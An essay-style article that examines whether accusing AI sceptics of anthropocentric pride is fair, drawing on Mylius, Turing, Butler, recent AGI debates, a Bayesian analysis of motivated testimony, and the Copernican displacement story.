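# Anthropocentrism and the Idea of Machine Successors to Human Intelligence

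## What anthropocentrism means, and what a successor would be

Anthropocentrism means putting humans at the centre of perception, beliefs about the world, or values. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people usually use the word as an accusation. Since the mathematician Alan Turing, some people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence have said that others reject the idea because it wounds human pride. Whether the accusation is fair depends on which kind of anthropocentrism the accusers mean and exactly what the others are rejecting.

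People may say "a machine will never really understand" for different reasons. One speaker has only ever met understanding in people and cannot picture it in anything else, which is a limit of perception. Another believes that understanding needs a living body and that no computer will have one, which is a factual belief. A third is expressing a value: human understanding is the kind that deserves respect, largely regardless of what the machine can do. Asking what would change the speaker's mind usually distinguishes these cases, because new evidence about machines can change the factual belief, but even a great deal of it may not change the value.

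### Three kinds of anthropocentrism

Mylius (2018), in *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, distinguishes perceptual, descriptive and normative anthropocentrism. A way of thinking is perceptually anthropocentric if it draws on data that reached somebody through human sense organs, as all human thought does. Mylius notes that the eye responds to light of roughly 380 to 800 nanometres and the ear to sound between about 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, while other animals detect signals outside those ranges. A microscope doesn't remove this limit, because a human eye still has to look through it. Ye (2025), in *Anthropocentrism*, an essay on the study of consciousness, compares the condition to wearing spectacles that nobody can take off.

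Being unable to picture non-human understanding is nobody's fault, but it reflects a limit of a person's imagination and does not justify the word "never". It would be more accurate to say "I might not recognise it if I saw it".

Thinking is descriptively anthropocentric when it starts from humans or measures other things against them. Mylius compares this with heliocentrism, since an astronomer can put the sun at the centre of the solar system without calling it morally superior to the planets. A textbook of human anatomy is human-centred in the same way, and this is not a flaw. Problems arise through what Mylius calls extrapolation. Researchers study something as it occurs in humans, name it without the qualifier ("language" instead of "human language"), forget that the concept came from one species, and then conclude that only humans have it.

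The mirror test shows how this happens. Psychologists took it from work on child development and used it to look for self-awareness in animals, many of which fail it. Ye cites a 2017 experiment by Horowitz that used smell instead of sight, in which dogs could tell their own altered scent from other scents. This doesn't prove that dogs are self-aware, since an animal might know its own smell without any idea of a self, but it does show that failing the mirror test proves little.

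Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, find two versions of the mistake in judgements of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. One is to treat every failure as proof that the model lacks an ability. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

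The other version treats an unfamiliar method as no ability at all. Suppose a model has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf hold that this model can add, but that a model that looks up answers in a table of memorised sums cannot, because the table is useless for a sum it does not contain. They care about method to the extent that it determines whether the ability carries over to new cases.

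Human thinking may be the only yardstick available for judging language models, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking done in language and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point but reject it as a requirement that machines must meet. They also warn against defining an ability by the physical make-up of whatever has it. If "understanding" means something that only a biological brain can do, then silicon machines lack it by definition, no experiment could show otherwise, and someone who says they will never understand is no longer making a prediction. Machines may well lack something that understanding requires, and it is not biased to argue for that on evidence.

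Normative anthropocentrism concerns what people value, and Mylius divides it into a passive and an active form. In the passive form, a human-centred starting point affects which questions people ask. Someone who assumes that humans stand apart from nature will ask what sets them apart, and will probably never ask what they share with everything else. The active form consists of claims that humans are superior, or rules based on such claims. "Only humans have rationality" is a descriptive statement, but it becomes actively normative when the speaker adds that humans are therefore better than everything else.

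People switch between the kinds of anthropocentrism without noticing. Faria and Paez (2014), in *Anthropocentrism and speciesism*, reject the argument that humans may favour humans because they cannot help being human. The premise is about the limits of human knowledge, while the conclusion is about whose interests count for more, and only the word "anthropocentrism" connects them. Zanghellini (2025), in *Affirming animal rights, anthropocentrically*, draws the same distinction but argues that humans cannot escape either kind.

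Mylius asserts a different link, from descriptive to normative anthropocentrism, claiming that anyone who thinks within a human-centred description of the world can build only a human-centred ethics on it. This claim seems too strong. Suffering does not depend on reasoning, so a person may believe that only humans reason and still give a dog's pain as much weight as a child's.

### Exceptionalism, speciesism and anthropomorphism

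Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ from everything else in kind, not only in degree. A distinctive trait is not enough to establish such a difference. Mylius observes that squid squirt ink when threatened, yet nobody concludes that squid are separate from nature. The hard case is a thought experiment in which howler monkeys develop symbolic language, then build microcomputers, then travel into space. It is unclear whether people would see those monkeys as separate from nature too.

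Anyone who answers no is an exceptionalist about humans as such, because no ability would ever be enough. Answering yes means giving up that view and treating certain abilities as what matters instead. But this position is still anthropocentric in the descriptive sense, because the monkeys qualified by matching human achievements in language, computers and spaceflight. The same argument applies to machines.

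Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. Philosophers disagree about the wording. Peter Singer, who popularized the idea, called it "a prejudice or attitude of bias". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) quotes that definition but chooses a more neutral one, to leave open whether the preference is wrong.

Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, argues for a broader definition that covers any unjustified disadvantage to those outside a given species, whatever reason people offer for it. Horta draws an analogy with someone who discriminates against other races on the ground that their culture is less developed, who is still a racist despite appealing to something other than race alone. This is a good argument about ordinary usage, but the narrow definition is more useful for discussing machines because it distinguishes people who deny a machine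 moral weight because it isn't human from those who do so because they believe it feels nothing.

Faria and Paez describe someone who likes birds, has no sympathy for any other non-human animal, and holds that birds' interests should always come before those of other non-human species. This person is a speciesist but does not put humans first. Normative anthropocentrism is therefore one of several forms of speciesism. Perceptual and descriptive anthropocentrism need not involve speciesism.

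Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something non-human without sufficient grounds. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a 2007 definition by Epley and colleagues that leaves out "without sufficient grounds" and includes only a tendency to give non-human agents "human-like characteristics". By that definition, a vet who says that a dog is in pain is anthropomorphising, even though the vet is very likely right.

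Mylius treats extrapolation as roughly the inverse of anthropomorphism, since it denies an animal an ability that the animal has in some non-human form. The two can still have the same cause. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) traces both the denial that machines think and the belief that they are conscious to anthropocentrism. This makes sense if both sides judge machines by comparing them with humans but reach opposite conclusions. The terms are also used inconsistently. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that in cognitive psychology "anthropocentric thinking" means reasoning about unfamiliar species by analogy to humans, which is close to what most people call anthropomorphism.

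Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute that shows how hard it can be to tell anthropomorphism from anthropocentrism. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy, so crediting them with one would be anthropomorphism. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzle also requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a tool. If that is right, the models failed at counting, and it would be anthropocentric to conclude from this that they can't reason by analogy. Deciding which label fits would require finding out how the models solve the puzzles.

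### What a successor would be

A successor is a non-human intelligence that surpasses humans and takes over their leading role, whether or not humans survive. This definition distinguishes capability, control and replacement. Capability is how well the machine does intellectual work of all kinds. Control is the power to make the decisions that shape what happens next. Replacement, in the strict sense, means that machines exist and humans no longer do. A successor must have superior capability and control, but it may never replace humans.

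Some sceptics expect machines to become highly capable without taking control. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* quotes one writer who faults the popular dystopian picture because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a machine could outthink everybody and still do only what people ask of it. The survey replies that above-human intelligence could be catastrophic whether it had complete autonomy or none. That seems right, since a very capable, obedient machine would serve whoever gave it orders. But humans would be behind a catastrophe of that kind, and the machine would not be a successor.

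Control can also pass to a machine that is no more intelligent than the people it displaces. An office hands over some control when it lets a program decide who receives a benefit, even if the program is less intelligent than the office's clerks. Humanity could also go extinct without a successor, for example if a plague killed everyone and left nothing in charge.

### Three questions, and what it means to take them seriously

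Predicting whether machines can surpass humans, and whether they would displace humans from their leading role, is separate from judging whether that would be good. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, or that it is inevitable and people should accept it. These are different attitudes, since a person can resign themselves to something they think dreadful.

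The positions below are illustrations, and each of them is consistent.

| Position | Can machines surpass us? | Would they displace us? | Would that be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed forecaster | Yes | Yes, unless people prevent it | No |
| Enthusiastic successionist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believer in obedient machines | Yes | No, people will keep control | No |
| Wistful doubter | No | No | Yes, if it could happen |
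| Critic of careless delegation | No | Yes, people will hand decisions to inferior machines | No |

The alarmed forecaster and the successionist agree on every matter of fact and disagree only about value. The believer in obedient machines shares the forecaster's values but expects a different future. The critic of careless delegation fears that machines will displace humans without surpassing them, and so without being successors. An answer to one factual question can be evidence about another. For example, if machines cannot surpass humans, they will not take over by outwitting them. But how terrible succession would be is no evidence about whether it can happen, and expecting it is no reason to welcome it.

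Taking a possibility seriously means giving it the probability and the preparation that the evidence warrants. A town that builds a flood wall takes floods seriously without wanting one. A one-in-a-hundred chance each year can justify the wall if a flood would submerge the town, though a far smaller chance might not. So a person can take machine successors seriously and still conclude from the evidence that they are unlikely. Someone who rules them out because the idea is humiliating, or believes in them because it is thrilling, has not taken them seriously. People who oppose a successor can also take the possibility seriously, and those who prepare hardest against one must think it possible.

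*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers posted more than 1,500 papers in 2024 with keywords related to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals. As of October 2026, companies and governments are deciding how much work and authority to give these systems, and who should supervise them. In making those decisions, they rely on some view of whether machines could surpass people and whether people would stay in charge.

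## Turing's charge that pride makes people reject thinking machines

In 1948, in 1950 and twice in or around 1951, Turing accused people of rejecting thinking machines for emotional reasons, though he did not always blame the same emotion. The idea of machines taking over from humans was much older. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, wrote a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applies Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery.

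### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to serve machines as intellect serves humans. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote. He predicted that over the ages humans would become "the inferior race", weaker than the machines and worse behaved, since machines feel no jealousy or greed.

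Butler expected people to live on alongside these successors, much as horses and dogs live with people, and probably to be better off, because the machines would need somebody to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. But Butler then demands that people destroy every machine at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. However, people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they depend on farming.

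It is hard to know how much of this Butler meant, because his letter also imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines". He warns that the subject may "humble our pride", but he does not accuse doubters of pride, as Turing does. He claims that no truly philosophic mind could doubt the outcome, which is a criticism of the doubters' intelligence. Cellarius feels humiliated, yet he believes in the successors and wants them destroyed, so wounded pride need not lead to disbelief.

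### Turing on why people resist

Turing read *Erewhon* in his youth. In 1948 he wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, for the National Physical Laboratory, the British government laboratory that had employed him to design a computer. It stayed unpublished in his lifetime, according to Andrew Hodges's website *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. The report lists five objections to intelligent machines. The first is an unwillingness to admit that humanity could have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing thought intellectuals felt this as much as anybody, because "they have more to lose". The second is a religious belief that building such machines would be "a sort of Promethean irreverence", a reference to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. Turing called both objections purely emotional and doubted argument would shift them, though he thought building the machines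 might.

Two years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. The paper also answers a list of objections, including the theological objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain, and likewise to a machine. He recalled that people in Galileo's time tried to refute Copernicus by quoting biblical verses that say the sun stood still and the earth never moves.

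Turing's comparison with Copernicus is about people who trusted scripture as evidence about astronomy, and it has nothing to do with pride. He allowed that their argument, though futile now, "made a quite different impression" before later knowledge was available. Freud had already described Copernicus as dealing a blow to human self-love, but Turing did not use that story here.

Turing discussed pride under what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he believed that it affected most of those who considered the subject. People like to think that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this superiority to be necessary, because then humans could never lose their "commanding position". He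 expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who prize thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not try to refute the objection, but offered consolation instead, suggesting that they might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

That objection combines fear of what thinking machines might do to people with pride in people's rank, which machines could threaten even if they did no harm. A translator may fear losing her income to a machine without caring whether humans are the cleverest beings on earth.

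Turing also thought that some disbelief came from poor generalisation rather than feeling. People told him that a machine would never be kind, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they had mostly generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, each of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide, from too small a sample, that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A modest person could make the same mistake, and meeting a different sort of machine might be enough to correct it.

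Turing also found pride in a serious argument against thinking machines. Mathematical logic shows that for any machine of a certain kind there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, and some people took this as proof that the human mind is superior. Turing conceded that catching a machine out in this way gives us "a certain feeling of superiority", but he still answered the argument. He replied that nobody had proved human minds are free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them.

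### The BBC talk

In May 1951 Turing gave a talk on BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, and told listeners that he would explain the various views "though not altogether impartially". He spent most of the talk arguing that a digital computer with the right programme will behave like a brain, if a brain is a machine that takes in data and prints out results. His reason was that digital computers are universal, meaning that they can be programmed to imitate any other machine of that sort.

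Turing listed the assumptions that a doubter could reasonably challenge. The brain's behaviour might be impossible to calculate even in principle, as the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics. The computer would need enough speed and storage, and Turing guessed it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. Nobody knew how to write the programme, which Turing considered the wisest ground for refusing to call computers brains. He said he fully agreed with this objection, though he expected somebody to find the programme eventually.

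After these rational arguments, Turing turned to the irrational ones. He said that many people are extremely opposed to the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea". He gave no evidence for this claim, which is much stronger than the one he had made a year earlier, when he traced a good deal of disbelief to hasty generalisation. The claim is also ambiguous, because someone "opposed to the idea" may believe that thinking machines are impossible or may simply not want them to exist. Dislike is a bad reason to believe they are impossible, but it is not irrational to dislike them and therefore not want them.

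In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing then separated pride from fear. Even if a machine thought better than people do but they kept it subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The people in this example stay in charge, so they have little to fear from the machine itself, but they still feel humiliated.

### What the pig and the rat are for

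Turing next asked his listeners to consider that the pig or the rat might supersede us, a theoretical possibility he thought "hardly controversial". People do not worry about it because they have lived beside pigs and rats for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer, and they assume any such change would take several million years. He said in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that machines might supersede us within the next thousand years.

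A doubter who grants that pigs could one day outthink humans has accepted that human superiority is not guaranteed to last. The doubter can then no longer argue that machines will never surpass us because nothing could, and needs a reason that applies to machines in particular.

A sceptic who thinks that thought requires living tissue can consistently accept that pigs could become clever while denying that computers could. Pigs already have brains, made of much the same stuff as ours, and evolution has turned simpler brains into human ones before. The comparison with pigs doesn't answer this sceptic, so Turing needs his argument about universality.

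The comparison is also a problem for Turing's explanation. Being surpassed by a pig would surely be humiliating, and in 1948 he had called the prospect of an animal superseding us "almost as disagreeable" as that of a machine doing so. Yet people admit that it could happen. If pride alone made them deny that they could have rivals, they would deny this too. Turing's answer is that the machines are nearer, but nearness explains fear better than it explains pride. Perhaps people's pride is hurt only when a rival looks real, and they admit that a pig could surpass them because admitting it has no consequences. Turing did not separate these explanations, and doing so would take experiments.

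At the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said it was customary to offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could imitate, such as writing good English or smoking a pipe. He offered none, because he did not believe in any such limit.

### Whom Turing was mocking

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant these remarks. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the visions of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot reads the remarks as "gentle mockery" with a serious edge. Others read them as satire aimed at intellectuals in positions of power. On this reading, Turing wanted to humble people who looked down on machines as they did on other species, nations and religions, and was much less interested in humbling humanity as a whole.

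Two of Turing's talks give good evidence that he was aiming his charge at intellectuals. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, he divided the people around a computer into "masters", who plan its work, and "servants", who feed it cards. He predicted that the computer would take over both jobs, but warned that the masters might refuse to be replaced and protect themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, he expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He added that we should eventually expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

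Turing also had real opponents in mind. In 1946 Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to The Times that the new machines would "in no way replace thought". In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He also complained that likening thought to machinery eroded religious beliefs on which social conduct depended. Turing told The Times that the sonnet comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

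Jefferson's complaint about religion is the closest thing in this episode to an open "heads in the sand" argument. His argument about consciousness does not depend on that complaint, and Turing answered it separately. He imagined a machine that could answer questions about a sonnet it had written, and asked whether Jefferson would still call its answers an easy contrivance.

The further suggestion that Turing hoped machines would spread power more evenly has weaker support. He clearly disliked the idea of automating the servants and sparing the masters, but that does not amount to a political programme. Satire is also weak evidence of how common a motive is. Turing agreed with one apparent target, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had attacked the phrase "electronic brain" in The Times. He quoted Hartree as calling it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether a machine could be built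 to think for itself, and said he thoroughly agreed.

### The charge since 2023

The recent version of the charge concerns whether machines already have general intelligence, which is a smaller claim than saying they could surpass us. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist who used to direct research at Google, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the language models of the day had achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine intelligence as broad as a person's.

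*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* gives four reasons why most commentators disagree with its claim: healthy scepticism about ways of measuring AGI, ideological commitment to other theories or techniques of AI, "devotion to human (or biological) exceptionalism", and concern about the economic implications. Only the devotion to exceptionalism resembles Turing's charge of pride, although the economic concern recalls the intellectuals he described as fearing for their jobs. The article calls the scepticism about measurement healthy, so commentators who withheld judgement on that ground did nothing wrong.

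Agüera y Arcas made the charge more sharply in an essay accompanying his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, written for Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. He wrote that many of the European and American "intelligentsia" had declared AI fake, and that the most extreme of them held that a model could only ever be a simulacrum of intelligence, whatever it did. In his view, people neither too invested in philosophical theories nor "too committed to human exceptionalism" would recognise the machines as intelligent. Like Turing, he suspects the educated more than the public. No performance by a machine could count against the extreme view, but people don't necessarily hold it out of pride, since a philosopher may have arguments that behaviour alone never settles whether something understands.

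A milder version of Turing's charge leaves out motives. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes a commentary in Nature by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argue that some artificial systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people make fair comparisons and "avoid anthropocentric biases". Such a bias can come from a badly designed comparison, like the grammar test that gave people training and the models none. Researchers can check for it more easily than for pride, because they can repeat the comparison on fair terms and see whether the result changes.

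The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turned the accusation of bad faith back on the believers. In their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), they called the Noema magazine claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Marcus (2023) instead pointed to the field's record in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer, and Marcus considered it still far from solved in 2023.

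Marcus's argument does not depend on humans being special. He generalises from past forecasts, much as Turing's doubters generalised from past machines, and the weakness is similar, since past premature announcements cannot show that every later one is premature. They are a reason to distrust people who announce breakthroughs, but they provide little evidence about what machines could eventually do. Still, a reply to Marcus has to address the forecasts and the machines, because his feelings about humanity are irrelevant to the argument.

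### The charge as an argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief deserves less trust because its cause is unrelated to its truth. Neither Turing nor his successors set theirs out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Many people deny that machines could surpass human intelligence.
2. They deny it because they want humans to be superior.
3. They would want that, and so would deny it, whether or not machines could surpass humans.
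4. If someone would deny a thing whether or not it was true, the denial is no evidence that it is false.
5. So these people's denials are no evidence that machines cannot surpass humans.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A father who says his daughter is the best violinist in her school would probably say so even if she weren't, so a sensible listener learns little from it. She may still be the best. Similarly, someone who wants to conclude that machines *can* surpass humans needs more than these premises. Inferring that a belief is false because people hold it out of vanity is an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

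Turing's charge depends mostly on its claim about motive, which has the least support. Turing relied on his impression of the people he argued with, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said only that it "seems to us" so. Surveys that ask people why they don't believe machines can think are better evidence. Someone who dislikes the thought of a superior machine may also know a good deal about computers, and their denial is then still some evidence against thinking machines.

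Even if the claim about motive is true, it gives us reason to doubt people's testimony, not their arguments. When someone says "machines will never do that" without giving a reason, a listener has only the speaker's judgement to go on, so it matters what shaped that judgement. When the speaker gives a reason, the listener can examine it. Eddington's objection from quantum mechanics would be just as strong however vain he was. The debunking argument therefore works best against people who offer no reasons, and hardly at all against those who do, such as Marcus.

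Pride still matters when people ask whether a machine successor would be good. If being outdone would humiliate them, that is some reason to think the outcome would be bad.

### How much a proud denial is worth

Some made-up numbers show how far the argument reaches. Suppose that a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that machines can surpass humans and that they cannot. Suppose also that a person denies the possibility with probability 0.8 if it is real, and with probability 0.9 if it is not. The listener now hears a denial. By Bayes' rule, the probability that machines cannot surpass humans becomes

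$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 0.53.$$

The denial has moved the listener's estimate from 50 per cent to about 53. It is weak evidence because the person was likely to say the same thing either way.

Pride could produce exactly these numbers if it led three people in four to deny that machines can think, whatever the truth. The rest would go by imperfect evidence, denying it with probability 0.2 if machines can think and 0.6 if they cannot. Across both groups, the probability of a denial would be 0.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The table shows how the value of a denial as evidence changes with the share of proud people.

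| Share who deny out of pride | Chance of denial if machines can surpass us | Chance of denial if they cannot | Probability of "cannot" after one denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |
| Three in four | 0.8 | 0.9 | 53% |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 | 50% |

More pride lowers the figure towards 50 per cent but never below it, so a successful charge of pride removes evidence against thinking machines without adding any in their favour. Suppose a listener began at 90 per cent for "cannot", perhaps because of a good argument about living tissue, and rose to 91 per cent after hearing the mixed group's denial. On learning that the speaker was one of the proud members, the listener would return to 90 per cent, because the speaker's pride doesn't affect the argument about living tissue.

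The result would fall below 50 per cent only if people denied the possibility more often when it was real than when it was not. That could happen if a rival provoked louder denials as it came closer. But anyone who claims that resistance proves the machines are coming would have to show this connection, and Turing does not show it in his remarks about pride.

The number of people who deny the possibility can also matter. If ten people from the mixed group each denied it independently, the listener would go from 50 per cent to about 76. In practice people read the same articles and repeat each other's arguments, so ten denials are usually much weaker evidence than that. Still, a large number of independent denials would be some evidence, even if many of the doubters were vain.

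Pride affects an admission that machines can surpass humans less than it affects a denial. In the mixed group, anyone who makes the admission must be going by the evidence, so it raises the listener's confidence that machines can surpass humans from 50 to 67 per cent, just as it would if nobody were proud. This holds only if nobody has a motive for saying yes.

### The believers have motives too

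That assumption is false. Someone who predicts superhuman machines may gain status as a prophet, or money if they work for or invest in a company that builds them. Some hope such machines will let them live forever. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, has examined the motives of people who welcome replacement by AI. Agüera y Arcas works for a company that sells AI. Turing was trying to build a thinking machine, and he warned his listeners that he was partial.

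The same arithmetic then applies in reverse. An enthusiast might predict superhuman machines with probability 0.9 if they are possible and 0.8 if they are not. Hearing that prediction would raise a listener's probability that they are possible from 50 to about 53 per cent. Hearing a proud denier as well would return it to exactly 50.

The motives on each side probably don't balance exactly. It is easier to show that someone has a salary at stake than that their pride is wounded, and a salary can push people toward either side. Turing, for example, expected opposition from intellectuals who feared losing their jobs. Critics also have reputations to protect. Discounting one side more than the other requires evidence of how strongly each motive affects what people say, which a list of motives does not provide.

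Both sides therefore have to argue from evidence about machines and minds. Turing has to defend the assumptions behind his argument from universality, above all that a brain is the kind of machine whose behaviour a computer could calculate. A sceptic has to say which of those assumptions fails, or name something else that thinking requires and explain why no machine could have it.

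## The story that Copernicus humbled humanity, and what historians say

Some people who accuse sceptics of pride cite history to support the charge. In the displacement story, Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each lowered humanity's standing, and the computer is often the fourth blow. Copernicus matters most here because people who tell the story begin with him and model the later blows on his. Nicolaus Copernicus, a Polish cathedral administrator and astronomer, published *De revolutionibus* in 1543, arguing that the Earth turns on its axis and travels round the sun. In the usual version, he removed humanity from the place of honour at the centre of the universe, and people resented it. Historians have contradicted that version since the 1930s.

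### How the story grew

Bernard le Bouvier de Fontenelle, who explained the new astronomy to general readers in France, gave the story its most influential early form in 1686. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, quotes an exchange from Fontenelle's dialogue about other worlds. A lady learns that the planets circle the sun and complains that Copernicus "had no great kindness for the earth", because he has taken all the other planets away from it and would have taken the moon too if he could. Fontenelle's own character replies that he is extremely pleased with Copernicus for having "humbled the vanity of mankind", who had seized the best place in the universe.

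In *The Bones of Copernicus*, Danielson traces the idea back before Fontenelle to Cyrano de Bergerac's comic voyage to the moon (1657), which mocked the "insupportable arrogance of Mankind". Cyrano offered no evidence that arrogance had led anyone to put the Earth at the centre. By 1810 the poet Goethe was writing, as though it were common knowledge, that Copernicus had obliged the Earth to give up "the colossal privilege of being the center of the universe".

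Darwin entered the story in 1882, when the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond called him "the Copernicus of the organic world" in a eulogy in Berlin. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* reprints long passages from the eulogy. Du Bois-Reymond said Copernicus had reduced the Earth to an insignificant planet and done away with the empyrean, the supposed home of the heavenly hosts beyond the outermost sphere. Yet people still thought of themselves as wholly separate from animals. Descartes, for example, held that only humans had souls and that beasts were automata.

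Darwin ended the separation between humans and other animals, but du Bois-Reymond did not describe this as a humiliation. He said that man now took "his proper place at the head of his brethren", related to the other animals but ranked above them.

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, made the story darker in lectures he gave between 1915 and 1917. He said that science had committed "two great outrages" against humanity's "naive self-love". The first was learning from astronomers that the Earth was a tiny speck in an almost unimaginably large system, and the second was learning from biologists that humans were not specially created and could not escape their animal nature. The third and "most bitter" blow was Freud's own discovery that the ego is not even master in its own house. The historian Gabriel Finkelstein told Scientific American that Freud had read du Bois-Reymond's eulogy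 and taken the comparison from it. If so, Freud kept the eulogy's pairing of Copernicus with Darwin but left out its idea that humanity had been promoted to head of the family.

Freud was more careful about Copernicus than many who repeat him. He admitted that scholars in ancient Alexandria had taught something very similar, and in this passage he mentioned violent opposition only in connection with Darwin.

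### Adding the machine

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call AI the "fourth decentering revolution" in the journal *Cognitive Computation*. They trace the idea of such revolutions to Freud. In their list, Copernicus removed humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin removed them from the pinnacle of biological life, and Freud removed the conscious ego from "the throne of the mind". They say AI is now removing humans from the apex of intelligence, a position humans had assumed nobody could challenge.

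This last loss doesn't require a conscious machine. Cambria and colleagues define intelligence by what a system can do. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures in hours where human teams would need months or years, and to AlphaGo, which beat professional players at Go. But they claim only that AI performs strongly on tasks under specified conditions, not that it has broad "cognitive superiority." That falls well short of removing humans from the apex, because a system can beat humans at particular tasks without surpassing them overall.

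The fourth supposed loss differs from the first three because machines may become humanity's rivals at thinking. The earlier discoveries were that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, that humans are related to other animals, and that people often misunderstand their own motives. None of these meant that anyone or anything had outdone humans, so even someone who took them calmly might mind being rivalled by machines.

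Cambria and colleagues predict that some people will treat AI as a mere tool that doesn't really understand anything, and that others will imagine it as a rival that takes control. They call both reactions defensive because both protect a flattering image of humanity. Like Turing's charge of pride, this is a claim about motives and does not show that either group is wrong. It would also be hard to disprove, because it fits both people who think too little of AI and people who think too much of it.

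They also take for granted an account of the first episode that historians dispute. They write that the old astronomy reinforced ideas of human exceptionalism and divine favour, and that many people experienced its fall as a loss of cosmic significance.

### Why the centre was the bottom

Before Copernicus, most educated Europeans got their physics from Aristotle. He taught that each element has a natural place and moves towards it. Earth, the heaviest, goes to the centre of the universe, and water, air and fire come above it in that order. In his account, a dropped stone falls towards the centre of the universe, and would do so even if the rest of the Earth were moved to the orbit of the moon. The Earth is at the centre because it is heavy, just as sediment settles at the bottom of a glass.

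Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, explains how people came to think of the centre of a sphere as its bottom. When they pictured the world as flat, the sky was up and the ground was down. When they came to picture the sky as a sphere surrounding the Earth, it was still up, so the bottom became the centre, the only point as far as possible from all of the sky. The centre was a better bottom than flat ground because something could always lie beneath the ground, but any path through the centre leads back up towards the sky.

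Medieval writers connected this low position with low worth. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides (1135–1204) compared the universe with an animal's body to show where the comparison fails. An animal's heart is in the middle, where the other organs protect it, but the finest part of the universe is the outermost sphere, and things become more turbid, solid, inert and dark towards the centre. He also warned readers not to think that the heavenly spheres and the angels exist for our sake.

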